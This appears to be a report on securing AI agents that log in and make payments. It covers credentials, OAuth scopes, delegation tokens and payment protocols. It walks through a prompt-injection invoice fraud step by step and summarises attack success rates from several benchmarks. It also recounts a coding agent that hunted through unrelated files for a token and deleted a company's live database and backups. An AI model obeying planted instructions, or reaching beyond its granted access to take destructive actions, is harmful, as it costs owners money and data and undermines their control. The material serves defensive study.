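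Security checks often miss a manipulated agent because they test whether a request comes with a valid login, and the agent has one. If the agent uses its owner's password, the bank may not know that an agent is involved.

What an attacker can gain depends on the agent's authority. Planted text can make a logged-out agent give a wrong answer, but it can't make the agent pay from an account the agent can't access.

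### From an invoice to a payment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes prompt injection as particularly hard to defend against, because it arrives in material that neither the user nor the developer controls. A supplier's invoice is one example.

Suppose a small company's agent reads incoming email, matches invoices to orders and pays them by bank transfer. A fraudster sends a file that looks like the cleaning firm's usual $400 monthly bill. The fraudster has also added text for the agent that a person is unlikely to notice, claiming that the company has already approved a change to the cleaning firm's bank details.

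1. The agent opens the file. Its language model now has the owner's instructions and the fraudster's passage in front of it, both as text, and has to work out which to follow.
2. The model takes the passage for part of the job and plans to update the bank details before paying.
3. The agent replaces the cleaning firm's account number with the fraudster's.
4. The agent orders the transfer. The bank finds a valid login, enough money and an ordinary amount, so it sends the $400.
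5. The agent reports that it has paid the cleaning bill, and the owner sees nothing odd until the real firm asks for its money.

A $500 cap would not stop this payment. A person asked to approve "$400 to the cleaning firm" would probably agree, unless the request showed that the account number was new. The most direct protection is a list of approved accounts that the agent cannot edit, with software outside the model that blocks payments to any other account.

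Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy and on what terms. The signature shows that nobody altered the mandate after it was signed, but the mandate may have been wrong from the start. Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, built a test version of the system and found that a payment with a valid signature may not reflect the user's wishes if someone manipulated what the agent read beforehand. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes the same point about the reasoning that produces a mandate.

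### A map of the threats

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, describes the invoice attack as one of 12 attack routes. In each, a weakness in one part of the system leads to harm in another. The survey groups the threats under five headings: agent integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance.

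Mao and colleagues call the invoice attack "prompt-to-transaction", because planted text leads to a payment that the owner did not want. In a "prompt-to-key" attack, planted text gets past the protection around the key that signs payments. They recommend keeping the key in a separate system from the model. If an attacker gets a copy of the key, switching off the agent won't help, because the attacker can sign payments without it.

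Outsiders can also attack through the agent's tools. A compromised tool might report a false price, leading the agent to make a bad purchase, or alter the payment after the agent has made a sound decision. Comparing prices from several sources helps against false reports, but guarding against altered payments requires checking that the payment sent matches the one ordered.

Mao and colleagues consider the most immediate risks to be prompt-to-transaction attacks, both kinds of tool attack, and compromised software components. The evidence for the 12 routes is uneven. They list three works that directly support prompt-to-transaction and only one for prompt-to-key, and they call two other routes speculative. Their survey also concentrates on blockchains and payments between programs, so it covers cards and ordinary bank transfers less completely.

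### Planted text, impostors, stolen credentials and persuasion

An attacker can exploit an agent's authority in several ways, and a control that works against one may be useless against another.

| Attack | Authority that the attacker exploits | Control that limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Any power held by an agent that reads outsiders' text | Approved recipients and payment caps, enforced outside the model |
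| False shop | Freedom to pay new sellers | Approved sellers, or a card that works at only one shop |
| False agent | Access that a shop, a bank or an owner means to give a genuine agent | Proof of identity that an impostor can't copy |
| Theft of a stored credential | Everything the credential opens | Narrow scope, early expiry and quick revocation |
| Persuasion | Power to set prices, give refunds or accept terms | Minimum prices and refund limits in the shop's software |

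A fake shop can advertise cheap ink, take the money and send nothing, without planting any instructions for the agent. The agent may have followed its owner's request perfectly, so training it to ignore planted text would not help.

A bot can impersonate an agent without the genuine agent being involved. It may persuade a shop that it acts for a customer, or persuade the customer to hand over a password. National Law Review reports that "fake agent" phishing campaigns against shops and payment systems are already under way, but doesn't give their number or the losses. A shop can ask for a digital signature that only the genuine agent's key can produce. Mao and colleagues point out that this signature doesn't show what the agent has permission to do, so the shop has to check permissions separately.

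Someone who steals an agent's credentials can use them without the agent. Cass gave its passwords to a caller, and a thief in that position could have used them this way. Instructions to the agent and confirmation steps in its software would not stop the thief, who would be using other software. Only limits attached to the credential itself would still apply, which is the main argument for narrow credentials.

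Persuasion is difficult to filter out because a shop's agent is supposed to listen to customers, and a customer who says that a parcel never arrived may be telling the truth. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested customer-service agents against customers who were trying to profit at the company's expense. These customers succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, the highest rate of any field tested. The paper calls their methods prompt injection, but *FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, puts false claims of authority and emotional appeals in a separate category. The separate category is more useful to a shop owner, who can cap refunds without having to decide whether each customer is honest.

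### What the tests have measured

Much of the testing in this field builds on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. As *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes it, an agent gets an ordinary task in banking, travel or office work, and one of its tools returns text containing an attacker's instruction, for example to send the attacker money. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

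*aiAuthZ* (2026) ran one of AgentDojo's standard attacks on banking agents that used two current models. *The Same Zero* (2026) ran four families of attack on an older kind of setup, with DeepSeek-chat as the model and extra warnings in the agent's instructions. It tried each family on every combination of AgentDojo's 16 banking jobs and 9 attackers' goals, for 576 cases in total.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) used a more realistic setup. The agent ran in OpenClaw on a real server, with working email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. Only one of the attackers' five goals was to transfer money. The others included copying wallet details and forwarding private email.

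*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in scenarios that included finance, online shopping and programming. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it, as in the last step of the invoice example.

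| Test | Agent's model | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ*, banking | Claude Fable 5 | 20 | 0% |
| *aiAuthZ*, banking | Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | 0% |
| *The Same Zero*, banking | DeepSeek-chat | 576 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, five goals | Claude Opus 4.6 | 169 | 10.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, five goals | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 169 | 29.6% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, many settings | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12,000 | 0.5% |
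| Dziemian and colleagues, many settings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 19,600 | 8.5% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the attacks and settings differ. The zeros are weak evidence because *aiAuthZ* made only 20 attempts on each model, all with one fixed attack.

Agents that resisted an attack sometimes still failed to do their owner's task. Without added defences, Fable 5 completed none of its owner's banking tasks while under attack, and Gemini 3 Flash completed 60%. An outsider who couldn't steal from these agents could still have stopped them from paying a bill.

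Zhao and colleagues' results show that an agent's security can depend heavily on the software around the model. Every attack through a group chat worked on all five models they tested. OpenClaw gave messages from strangers in the chat the same label as messages from the owner, so the model had little basis for treating them differently. These attacks account for 15 of the 18 successes against Claude Opus 4.6, while only one of the 50 email attacks succeeded against that model. A company could remove most of this risk without waiting for a better model by correcting the label or keeping the agent out of group chats.

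The competition's rates probably overstate the danger of a single attempt in ordinary use. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks of that kind.

### Whether better models will resist

There is good evidence that newer models resist prompt injection better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), tested seven models in 100 scenarios each. The attackers were AI agents that could make up to 320 attempts per scenario and learn from their failures. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted every attempt in 1% of the scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10% and Gemini 4 Argon in 66%. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the agent's job, so models might be more suspicious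 of a request to move money. The tests also ran without Google's protections outside the model.

The same report gives reason to doubt that progress will end the problem, because attackers get better models too. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in the first 150 tries when the attackers used one of the Flash models. When they used Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios. More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant, either. In the competition, the most capable Claude model was also the hardest of the Claude models to attack, but across all 13 models the link between ability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant.

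A model can also be very resistant and still fail often enough to matter, because an attacker can repeat an attempt cheaply. Suppose an attack works 0.1% of the time, and a fraudster makes 10,000 independent attempts:

Expected successes = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. A rate of 0.1% is plausible for a strong model facing a strong attacker. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, attackers succeeded against Argon within 320 tries in 34% of scenarios, or roughly 0.1% per try if every scenario was equally hard.

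One owner's risk depends on how many of the attempts reach their agent. An agent that reads ten such messages a month would have about an 11% chance of failing at least once in a year. A bank or a provider with many customers should expect to deal with all ten successful attempts.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Dziemian and colleagues found that near-copies of a single attack worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. If a fraudster sends identical text to 10,000 agents that share a model, the expected number of failures can still be ten, but nearly all the agents may resist, with a small chance that thousands fail together. A provider that notices the first few failures can also block the rest.

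Cheap attempts also limit how much a better model can deter fraud. Suppose each message costs the fraudster one cent, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success brings in $400. Then 10,000 messages cost $100 and bring in $4,000 on average. A model that is fooled a tenth as often cuts that income to $400, which is still profitable. The fraudster would lose money only if the success rate fell below 0.0025%.

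A control outside the model can directly reduce an attacker's income. In *The Same Zero*, software refused any transfer that wasn't to one of six approved accounts, whatever the model had decided. Zhao and colleagues tested a broader check that reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, no attack succeeded, and the check interrupted only 9 of 899 actions during ordinary work. They designed the check for these particular attacks and tested it on one model, so a new attack might succeed.

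Strict lists of approved recipients can block legitimate payments. In *aiAuthZ*, such a list reduced the share of ordinary banking tasks that the agents completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a first payment to someone new. Both models had already resisted every attack in that small test without the list, so it lowered task completion with no measured gain in security. An owner who pays the same six suppliers every month would hardly notice the restriction, but one who often pays new people would need a way to approve them.

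## Giving an agent access to accounts

Someone who manipulates an agent can misuse only the access the agent has, so the choice of login method partly determines how much damage they can do. The table lists five methods, roughly in order of how much control the owner keeps.

| Method | What the agent can do | Who appears in the service's records |
|---|---|---|
| Share the password | Anything the owner can do, and pass the password on | The owner |
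| Use a browser that is already logged in | Anything the owner can do in the open sessions | The owner |
| Have software fill in a stored password | Anything the owner can do, on the sites the owner has chosen | The owner |
| Issue a limited access token | Whatever the token's scope allows | Usually the agent's software, linked to the owner |
| Give the agent its own account | Whatever that account's role allows | The agent |

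The order is only rough. An agent with its own account and administrator rights has far more power than one with a read-only token.

### From shared passwords to separate accounts

Sharing a password is quick, but the agent can change the password or repeat it to a stranger, as Cass did. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes password sharing with agents as a common practice that leaves gaps in accountability. Those gaps matter most for transactions such as payments, where a bank may need to prove who gave the order. A bank may also refuse an agent that uses a customer's password.

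An agent working in its owner's logged-in browser doesn't need the password, but it can reach every site where the owner is signed in. Security Informed, summarising a paper from the OpenID Foundation, reports that agents controlling a browser bypass standard security checks. The owner can limit the agent's access by giving it a separate browser profile signed in to only one shop.

Password-filling software keeps the password from the model, so planted text can't make the model reveal it. If the software checks the site's address first, it also won't type a bank password into an imitation of the bank's page. As with OpenAI's cloud browser, though, the agent can still act in the account while the session is open. The protection also fails if the agent can ask the owner for the password. NIST notes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets software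 request information from the user during a task. The protocol advises against using this feature for sensitive information.

A token or a separate account can restrict what the agent does after it logs in, but only if the service offers suitable scopes or roles and enforces them. Some tokens and keys have no useful limits. According to NIST, fixed keys for connecting software to a service typically give broad access, and anyone who obtains one can use it.

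### How delegated login works

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to an account at another. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The same procedure could let a bookkeeping agent read a small company's bank transactions.

1. Request: the agent's software sends the owner to the bank's website and asks for the scope "read transactions".
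2. Consent: the owner logs in at the bank, sees what the agent has asked for, and agrees. The password goes only to the bank.
3. Token: the bank issues an access token with that scope to the agent's software.
4. Use: the software sends the token with every request. The bank supplies the transactions but refuses to make a transfer, because the scope doesn't cover it.
5. Expiry: the token stops working after a set time, such as an hour.
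6. Renewal: the software exchanges a second credential, called a refresh token, for a new access token. The owner doesn't have to log in again.

The owner can later disconnect the agent without changing the bank password or affecting other apps.

A refresh token lets an agent renew its access while its owner is asleep, so a one-hour access token doesn't necessarily limit the agent to an hour. If the bank accepts the refresh token for 90 days, the owner has in effect granted 90 days of access. A thief who copies only the access token can use it for at most an hour, but one who also gets a usable refresh token may have access for the full 90 days.

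Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a stolen token is useless without the key. This doesn't help if the thief can also use the key, or if an outsider manipulates the agent that legitimately holds both.

### What a payment permission leaves out

Suppose the bookkeeping agent also has to pay the cleaning firm's $400 bill, and the owner grants it the scope "send payments". That scope doesn't specify the amount, the recipient or the bill that justifies the payment. The agent could use the same token to send $4,000 to a stranger, and the bank would treat the request as authorized unless some other limit applied.

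Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, allows more detailed permissions. The agent could ask for permission to make one payment of $400 to a particular account, and the bank could refuse anything else. NIST reports that concerns about broad, fixed scopes prompted the extension.

Detailed requests control the amount and recipient of a payment better than its purpose. A bank can check a $400 payment against a $400 limit, but it can't easily tell whether anyone cleaned the office. In the invoice attack described earlier, a deceived agent could submit a detailed request for permission to pay the fraudster.

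If every permission covered one payment, an agent that made 600 purchases a month would need 600 approvals. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading, and attackers already exploit this habit by sending repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. One proposed remedy is for the user to approve a plan covering several actions. The plan would have to be specific, since permission to "handle this month's bills" would restore most of the broad authority that single-payment permissions are meant to limit.

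Companies also have trouble limiting what agents use their access for. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites an analysis by the software company Kiteworks in which 63% of organisations could not enforce such limits. Zuplo cautions that this is a vendor's figure.

### The PocketOS database deletion

A token can give much broader access than its owner realises. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental companies.

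According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It then searched unrelated files and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the data.

PocketOS had created the token for a different job. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Jer Crane, the company's founder, says the token was meant only for adding and removing web addresses. However, it also worked for every other operation that software could request from Railway, including deleting storage. Crane complains that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token, and says PocketOS would never have stored it had it known.

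In nine seconds, the agent used the token to delete a storage volume containing the database and its recent backups. The newest remaining backup was three months old, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the company eventually recovered the data.

The Verge also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account. This matters most for the agent's motives. Crane's title, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, calls the agent's explanation a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence because it may not describe what led to the action. The evidence about the token is better, since Crane could describe why his company had created it.

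The token was too powerful, and the company had stored it in a file the agent could read. Correcting either fault would probably have prevented this deletion. With a token limited to web addresses, the agent might have taken the company's website offline, but it could not have deleted the database.

Even with its own identity, the agent could still have used a bearer token it found. Confining the task to a test environment did not protect the live data either. An estimate of what an agent could damage should therefore account for any credential it can find, as well as those its owner gives it.

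Coding agents are especially likely to find stray credentials. Many run on a developer's own computer under the developer's user account, so they can read any file the developer can. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and recommends running such agents in a restricted environment. An owner can search the files an agent will be able to read and remove any keys before starting it. Owners should also test a new token with a harmless request that its scope should forbid. Keeping backups under a separate credential would limit the damage if these precautions failed.

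### A credential that records the delegation

A service that receives even a narrow token may not be able to tell that an AI agent is using the token, what the agent can do, or exactly what the agent's owner has permitted. South and colleagues propose supplying this information through three linked credentials that build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that confirms who a user is. An identity provider, which handles the user's login, would vouch for the user and keep a registration of the agent.

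| Credential | Origin | Contents | What a bank or shop can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The identity provider, after the user logs in | Information about the user | Which user the provider vouches for |
| Agent-ID token | Registration of the agent, by the user or automatically through its vendor | A unique identifier and, if wanted, the agent's abilities, limitations and links to other systems | Which agent this is and what its registration claims |
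| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | References to the other two tokens, limits on scope, and conditions such as an expiry date | Whether this user authorised this agent, on what terms, and whether the permission is still valid |

The delegation token can refer to the user's and the agent's tokens by their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. If anyone altered either token, its hash would no longer match the one in the delegation token. The delegation token may also summarise the agent's goal and give an address where the service can record what the agent does.

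Suppose an office manager named Dana authorises an agent to buy up to $100 of paper. The agent presents all three credentials to a supplier, whose software checks the signatures, the hashes and the expiry date. The software accepts an order for $80 and refuses one for $900. The supplier's records then show that the agent placed the $80 order and that Dana had authorised it.

If planted text had led the agent to buy the wrong paper, every check would still pass, as with a signed mandate. The abilities listed in an agent's registration may also be exaggerated unless someone has tested them.

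A permission that each supplier checks separately can't limit total spending. If Dana's agent shows the same $100 permission to ten suppliers, it could spend $1,000, because each supplier sees only its own order. To enforce a total of $100, the suppliers would have to consult a shared record, or all the payments would have to go through one account with that limit.

South and colleagues also distinguish limits on the tasks an agent may perform from limits on the resources it may use, such as files, tools or accounts. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule that a folder is read-only, but "draft a financial report" is much harder to turn into a complete set of rules. They therefore recommend basing protection on resource limits.

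A user could describe those limits in plain language. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may read and edit the directories for "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. A language model turns this into formal rules, which the user checks before they take effect. The method is convenient, but its safety depends on the user noticing errors in the translation. A user who doesn't know that the project's budget is in a folder called "misc" could approve a rule that exposes it.

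Relying on one identity provider also creates a privacy risk, because the provider may be able to record which services a person's agent visits. South and colleagues consider verifiable credentials as an alternative. These can reveal only the facts a service needs and don't always require contact with a central provider. South and colleagues expect that combining them with OpenID Connect will be the most practical option, because OpenID Connect has better-tested procedures for renewing and withdrawing tokens.

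### Standards still under development

Several organisations are developing ways to identify agents and record their permissions, and they agree on much. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper by Bunyea, Moskowitz and colleagues (2025) on identity management for agents. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) reports that the white paper identifies eight urgent security gaps, including the inability to distinguish a user's actions from an agent's. The proposed remedy is a separate credential showing that the agent acts on the user's behalf.

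This closely resembles the proposal by South and colleagues, but it isn't independent support for that proposal, because Tobin South co-chairs the OpenID Foundation group that produced the white paper. Some of his co-authors on the proposal also contributed to the white paper.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, is developing an Open Delegation & Identity Standard. The standard is meant to link the principal, the authority the principal has delegated, and the particular copy of the agent taking the action. Identifying the copy matters when a company runs 50 copies of an agent and only one has permission to pay suppliers.

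NIST's work on agent access is still some way from a finished standard. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in February how to give an agent the minimum necessary access when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. They planned to focus on agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

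NIST has since broadened this work. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses to the paper helped shape the ten principles NIST published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The principles cover consumers' agents as well as companies', and call for agents with their own identities, minimal and temporary access, and records that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it still has to demonstrate them and publish a practical guide.

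In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens, a type of credential. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, the guidelines emphasise measures including checking tokens, managing them throughout their life and monitoring their use.

A company can register its own agents and require them to use approved logins, but a shop has little control over a customer's agent. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for secure logins, is considering ways to link an agent's credential to its user, though this work is at an early stage. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easy to use.

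### Proving which organisation an agent represents

A supplier may need to know whether the company an agent acts for exists and whether someone there had the authority to appoint the agent. *Agentic AI in Payments*, a September 2026 working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), addresses both questions. GLEIF oversees a system of identification codes for companies and other legal entities.

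The paper proposes an Agent Mandate Credential based on a digitally verifiable version of these codes. An agent could use it to prove its identity, its delegated authority and its connection to an organisation. The credential would have wider uses than the shopping mandates described earlier. For example, a treasury department could use it to authorise an agent to pay suppliers, who could trace that authority back to the company.

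GLEIF expects organisations to use groups of agents, some of which may exist only for a short task. A company that started 200 agents in a morning would struggle to wait for an outside body to approve a new credential for each. It would need to issue and withdraw the credentials itself, in a way that still let outsiders verify that they came from the company. GLEIF sees this as a problem for systems that rely on a third party at every step.

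The proposal would also give GLEIF's codes a new use, so GLEIF has a stake in viewing them favourably. The paper accepts that trust systems must be affordable and must not lock users into one platform. A small shop has little reason to pay for company credentials if most of its customers' agents don't have any.

### Logins for software workers

At a bank or a large company, an agent can have its own login, a human manager and a defined job, much like an employee. If an agent that checks whether payment instructions are complete has its own login, the records distinguish its approvals from a clerk's. The records should also name the employee responsible for the agent.

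Existing systems can do much of this. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, which issues identities to running programs, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across an organisation. With SCIM, a company that retires an agent could close its accounts in twelve systems through one procedure. Somebody must still know that the agent exists and record when its job ends.

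Separate identities also support separation of duties, the practice of requiring different people to do different steps of a sensitive process. One employee might add a supplier's bank details and another approve the first payment, so that neither alone can easily send money to a false supplier. If one agent uses both employees' passwords, the payment software records two people although only the agent has acted. If the agent has its own identity, the software can recognise it and block it from doing both jobs.

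Assigning the two jobs to different agents restores only part of the protection. Two agents on the same model may accept the same forged invoice, and one may be able to start the other and give it instructions. For a payment to a new supplier, the second check should come from a person or from software that uses independent information, such as a confirmed account number. The company should also prevent an agent from appointing its own approver.

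Administrator rights can defeat these arrangements, because they may let an agent create accounts, change permissions and delete records in a system. A $500 limit in that system gives little protection if the agent can raise it or create another account without one. The records are also less reliable as evidence if the agent can edit them.

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on this kind of risk in May 2026. As Zuplo quotes it, they recommend limiting access to the "exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". They also warn that when an agent with excessive rights acts under a trusted identity, its records can look legitimate, which can delay discovery of a problem.

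Some maintenance work requires powerful access, but the agent rarely needs it constantly. A company can give an agent read-only access to inspect a database and prepare a change. A person can then review the change and issue a credential that permits that operation for ten minutes. The agent could still make a mistake in that time, so the credential should not also give access to the backups.

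## Giving an agent the means to pay

An agent that can log in to a shop still needs a payment instrument to buy anything. The table compares five ways an owner could let an agent pay for a $30 shirt.

| Method | Who holds the secret | What the owner can limit | Who enforces the limit | How to reverse a mistaken payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved card | The shop, browser or payment service that stores the card | Usually only the card's overall limit | The card issuer | Shop refund or card dispute |
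| Prepaid or single-use virtual card | The issuer, and the agent if it types in the number | Amount, number of payments, expiry, sometimes the shop | The card issuer | Shop refund or card dispute, depending on the card |
| Restricted payment token | A payment company keeps the card number, and the agent's platform gets the token | Shop, total and time | The payment company | Shop refund or dispute on the underlying card |
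| Signed mandate | The user's device or the agent's provider holds the signing key, and the agent may hold a second key | Items, quantity, shops, amount, dates and repeat purchases | The shop checks the order, and payment companies check the payment | The same way as the underlying payment, with the mandate as evidence |
| Crypto wallet | The owner, a wallet company or the agent | The balance, plus any rules in the wallet | The wallet's code or the wallet company | Only if the recipient sends the money back |

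Owners can combine these methods. A mandate, for example, is a signed permission that still needs a card or other source of money to fund the payment.

### Saved cards and virtual cards

A card saved in a shop account is convenient because the agent never has to see the number. But it also gives the agent far more spending power than it needs to buy a shirt. If the card has $5,000 of available credit, an agent logged in to the shop could spend all of it there.

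A virtual card is a card number without a plastic card, and it may draw on a prepaid balance or an ordinary account. The issuer can close a single-use number after one payment, and some issuers let the owner cap the amount or restrict the card to a single shop. For the shirt, the owner might create a single-use card with a $35 limit to leave room for delivery. A similar card with a $15 limit would have prevented Operator's egg purchase.

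A card's spending limit is hard to set when the final price is uncertain. A $30 card fails if the shop adds $4.50 for delivery, while a $100 card lets the agent buy a much more expensive shirt by mistake. The card also doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong shirt if its price is under the limit.

An agent that types in the card number could give it to a fake shop. Whoever runs the shop could then take at most $35, and only until the owner uses or cancels the card. Owners should check how the issuer handles refunds before cancelling a card, since shops usually send refunds to the card used for the purchase.

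### Stripe's token and the checkout in ChatGPT

A restricted payment token lets an agent pay without a card number. Stripe, a company that processes online payments, developed the Shared Payment Token for apps such as ChatGPT. Each token is limited to one shop and the total of one basket.

To buy the shirt, the user chooses it in the chat and selects a payment method at a checkout that Stripe provides. Stripe then issues a token limited to that shop and to $30. ChatGPT passes the token to the shop, which uses it to take the payment.

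Stripe's token was the first to follow OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which describes how a payment company can issue such tokens for purchases in ChatGPT. Each delegated payment works only once and has set allowances. The shop, rather than OpenAI, is the merchant of record, meaning the business that sells the goods and takes the payment. According to OpenAI, the shop can accept or decline the order and handles delivery, returns and customer support.

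These restrictions make a stolen token much less useful than a stolen card number. They don't reduce the harm if the agent buys a $30 shirt in the wrong size from the intended shop.

OpenAI launched this checkout, called Instant Checkout, in September 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reports that subscribers could pay with the card they already used for ChatGPT or add another. Crowdfund Insider's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT Reflects Enormous Challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI scaled it back in March 2026 to focus on shops' own sites and integrated services.

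Only about 12 of the millions of shops that use Shopify's software had joined, according to The Keyword. It adds that users preferred to pay on familiar sites, where their cards and past orders were already saved, and that keeping product information up to date was difficult. EMARKETER's *How payment providers should react to OpenAI’s Instant Checkout walkback* interprets the retreat as a sign of weak demand. Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, quoted in Crowdfund Insider, blames the difficulty of connecting agents to online shops. Both could be right, since customers have little reason to use a checkout that covers so few shops.

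None of these explanations concerns a fault in the token. Stripe designed it for other apps too, so OpenAI's retreat is weak evidence about whether restricted tokens are safe or useful. OpenAI had intended to take a share of each sale, but Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* says it was unclear whether this would continue when customers paid through other companies' apps.

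### The shirt in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A Shared Payment Token limits where the money goes and how much the shop can take. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also records what the user agreed to buy. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses one signed record for the goods, the Checkout Mandate, and another for the payment, the Payment Mandate.

Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed one approves a particular order. Many older descriptions use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate, which come from version 0.1. FARIGATE, a product that checks mandates, warns its users about this difference.

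The protocol also names several participants. The credential provider supplies the means of payment and could be a digital wallet that stores the user's card. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user approves a mandate. It must run on ordinary software without a language model, so the agent can't make up what appears there.

When the user is present, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase that would work like this:

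1. The agent finds the shirt and goes to the checkout. The shop signs a record of the order, which lists one shirt for $30.
2. The agent chooses a card from the credential provider's options and prepares the contents of both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the user these contents. The user approves with a fingerprint or similar check, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's key.
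4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its current order and starts the payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token and Payment Mandate belong to this order, and takes the $30.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the shop signs one for the order.

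Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed order. If the shop raised the price to $40 after the user approved, the new order would have a different hash and the old approval wouldn't match it.

AP2 also allows the signature in step 3 to come from the company behind the agent instead of the user. In this "trusted agent provider" arrangement, the company obtains the user's approval and then signs with its own key. The signature is proof to shops and payment companies that the company vouches for the approval, but it is weaker evidence than the user's own signature if the user and the company later disagree about what happened.

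### Buying the shirt while the user is away

Now suppose the shirt costs $45 and the user wants to buy it as soon as the price falls to $30, which may happen overnight. The user can't approve an order that doesn't exist yet, so they approve conditions instead.

The agent must first restate what it thinks the user wants. It then prepares an open Checkout Mandate for one shirt in a particular size and colour from an approved shop, and an open Payment Mandate for up to $30. The trusted surface shows the user these conditions, checks the user's identity and signs both mandates. The mandates include the agent's public key, a code that others can use to check the agent's signature. Someone who copied the mandates couldn't use them without the agent's matching private key.

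When the price falls at 3 a.m., the shop signs an order for $30. The user signed the open mandates before this order existed, and the agent now prepares the closed mandates and signs them itself. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the shop. Each recipient checks the purchase against the user's conditions before continuing.

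A shop that is unsure whether an order meets the user's needs can refuse to proceed until the user confirms it. AP2 gives the example of a request that doesn't identify a specific product. This could prevent some mistakes, though a shop that wants the sale may hesitate to ask.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. In the documentation's sample, a mandate for a $199 pair of trainers allows up to $200 and lasts one hour. Someone waiting for a shirt to go on sale might need a mandate that lasts several weeks, and the agent would have permission to spend the money throughout that time.

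#### Repeat purchases

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists other possible conditions, including approved payment methods, a date range, a frequency and a total budget. A user could permit one purchase a month of up to $30, for at most 12 months, with a total budget of $300. If every shirt cost $30, the agent would reach the budget after ten purchases.

A budget works only if somebody keeps a running total of spending. The credential provider is well placed to do this because it receives the Payment Mandate for each purchase.

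The same applies to accidental double purchases. The specification prohibits an agent that has used an open mandate from presenting another until the first attempt has failed. But it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so this rule shouldn't be the only safeguard. If the agent broke the rule, a credential provider could still refuse a second payment under a mandate meant for one shirt.

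The specification is also inconsistent about how to write amounts. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, so $30 should appear as 3000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote 3000 to mean cents and another's read it as dollars, the shirt's limit would become $3,000. Developers can test for this by attempting a $31 purchase under a $30 mandate.

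#### How far AP2 has spread

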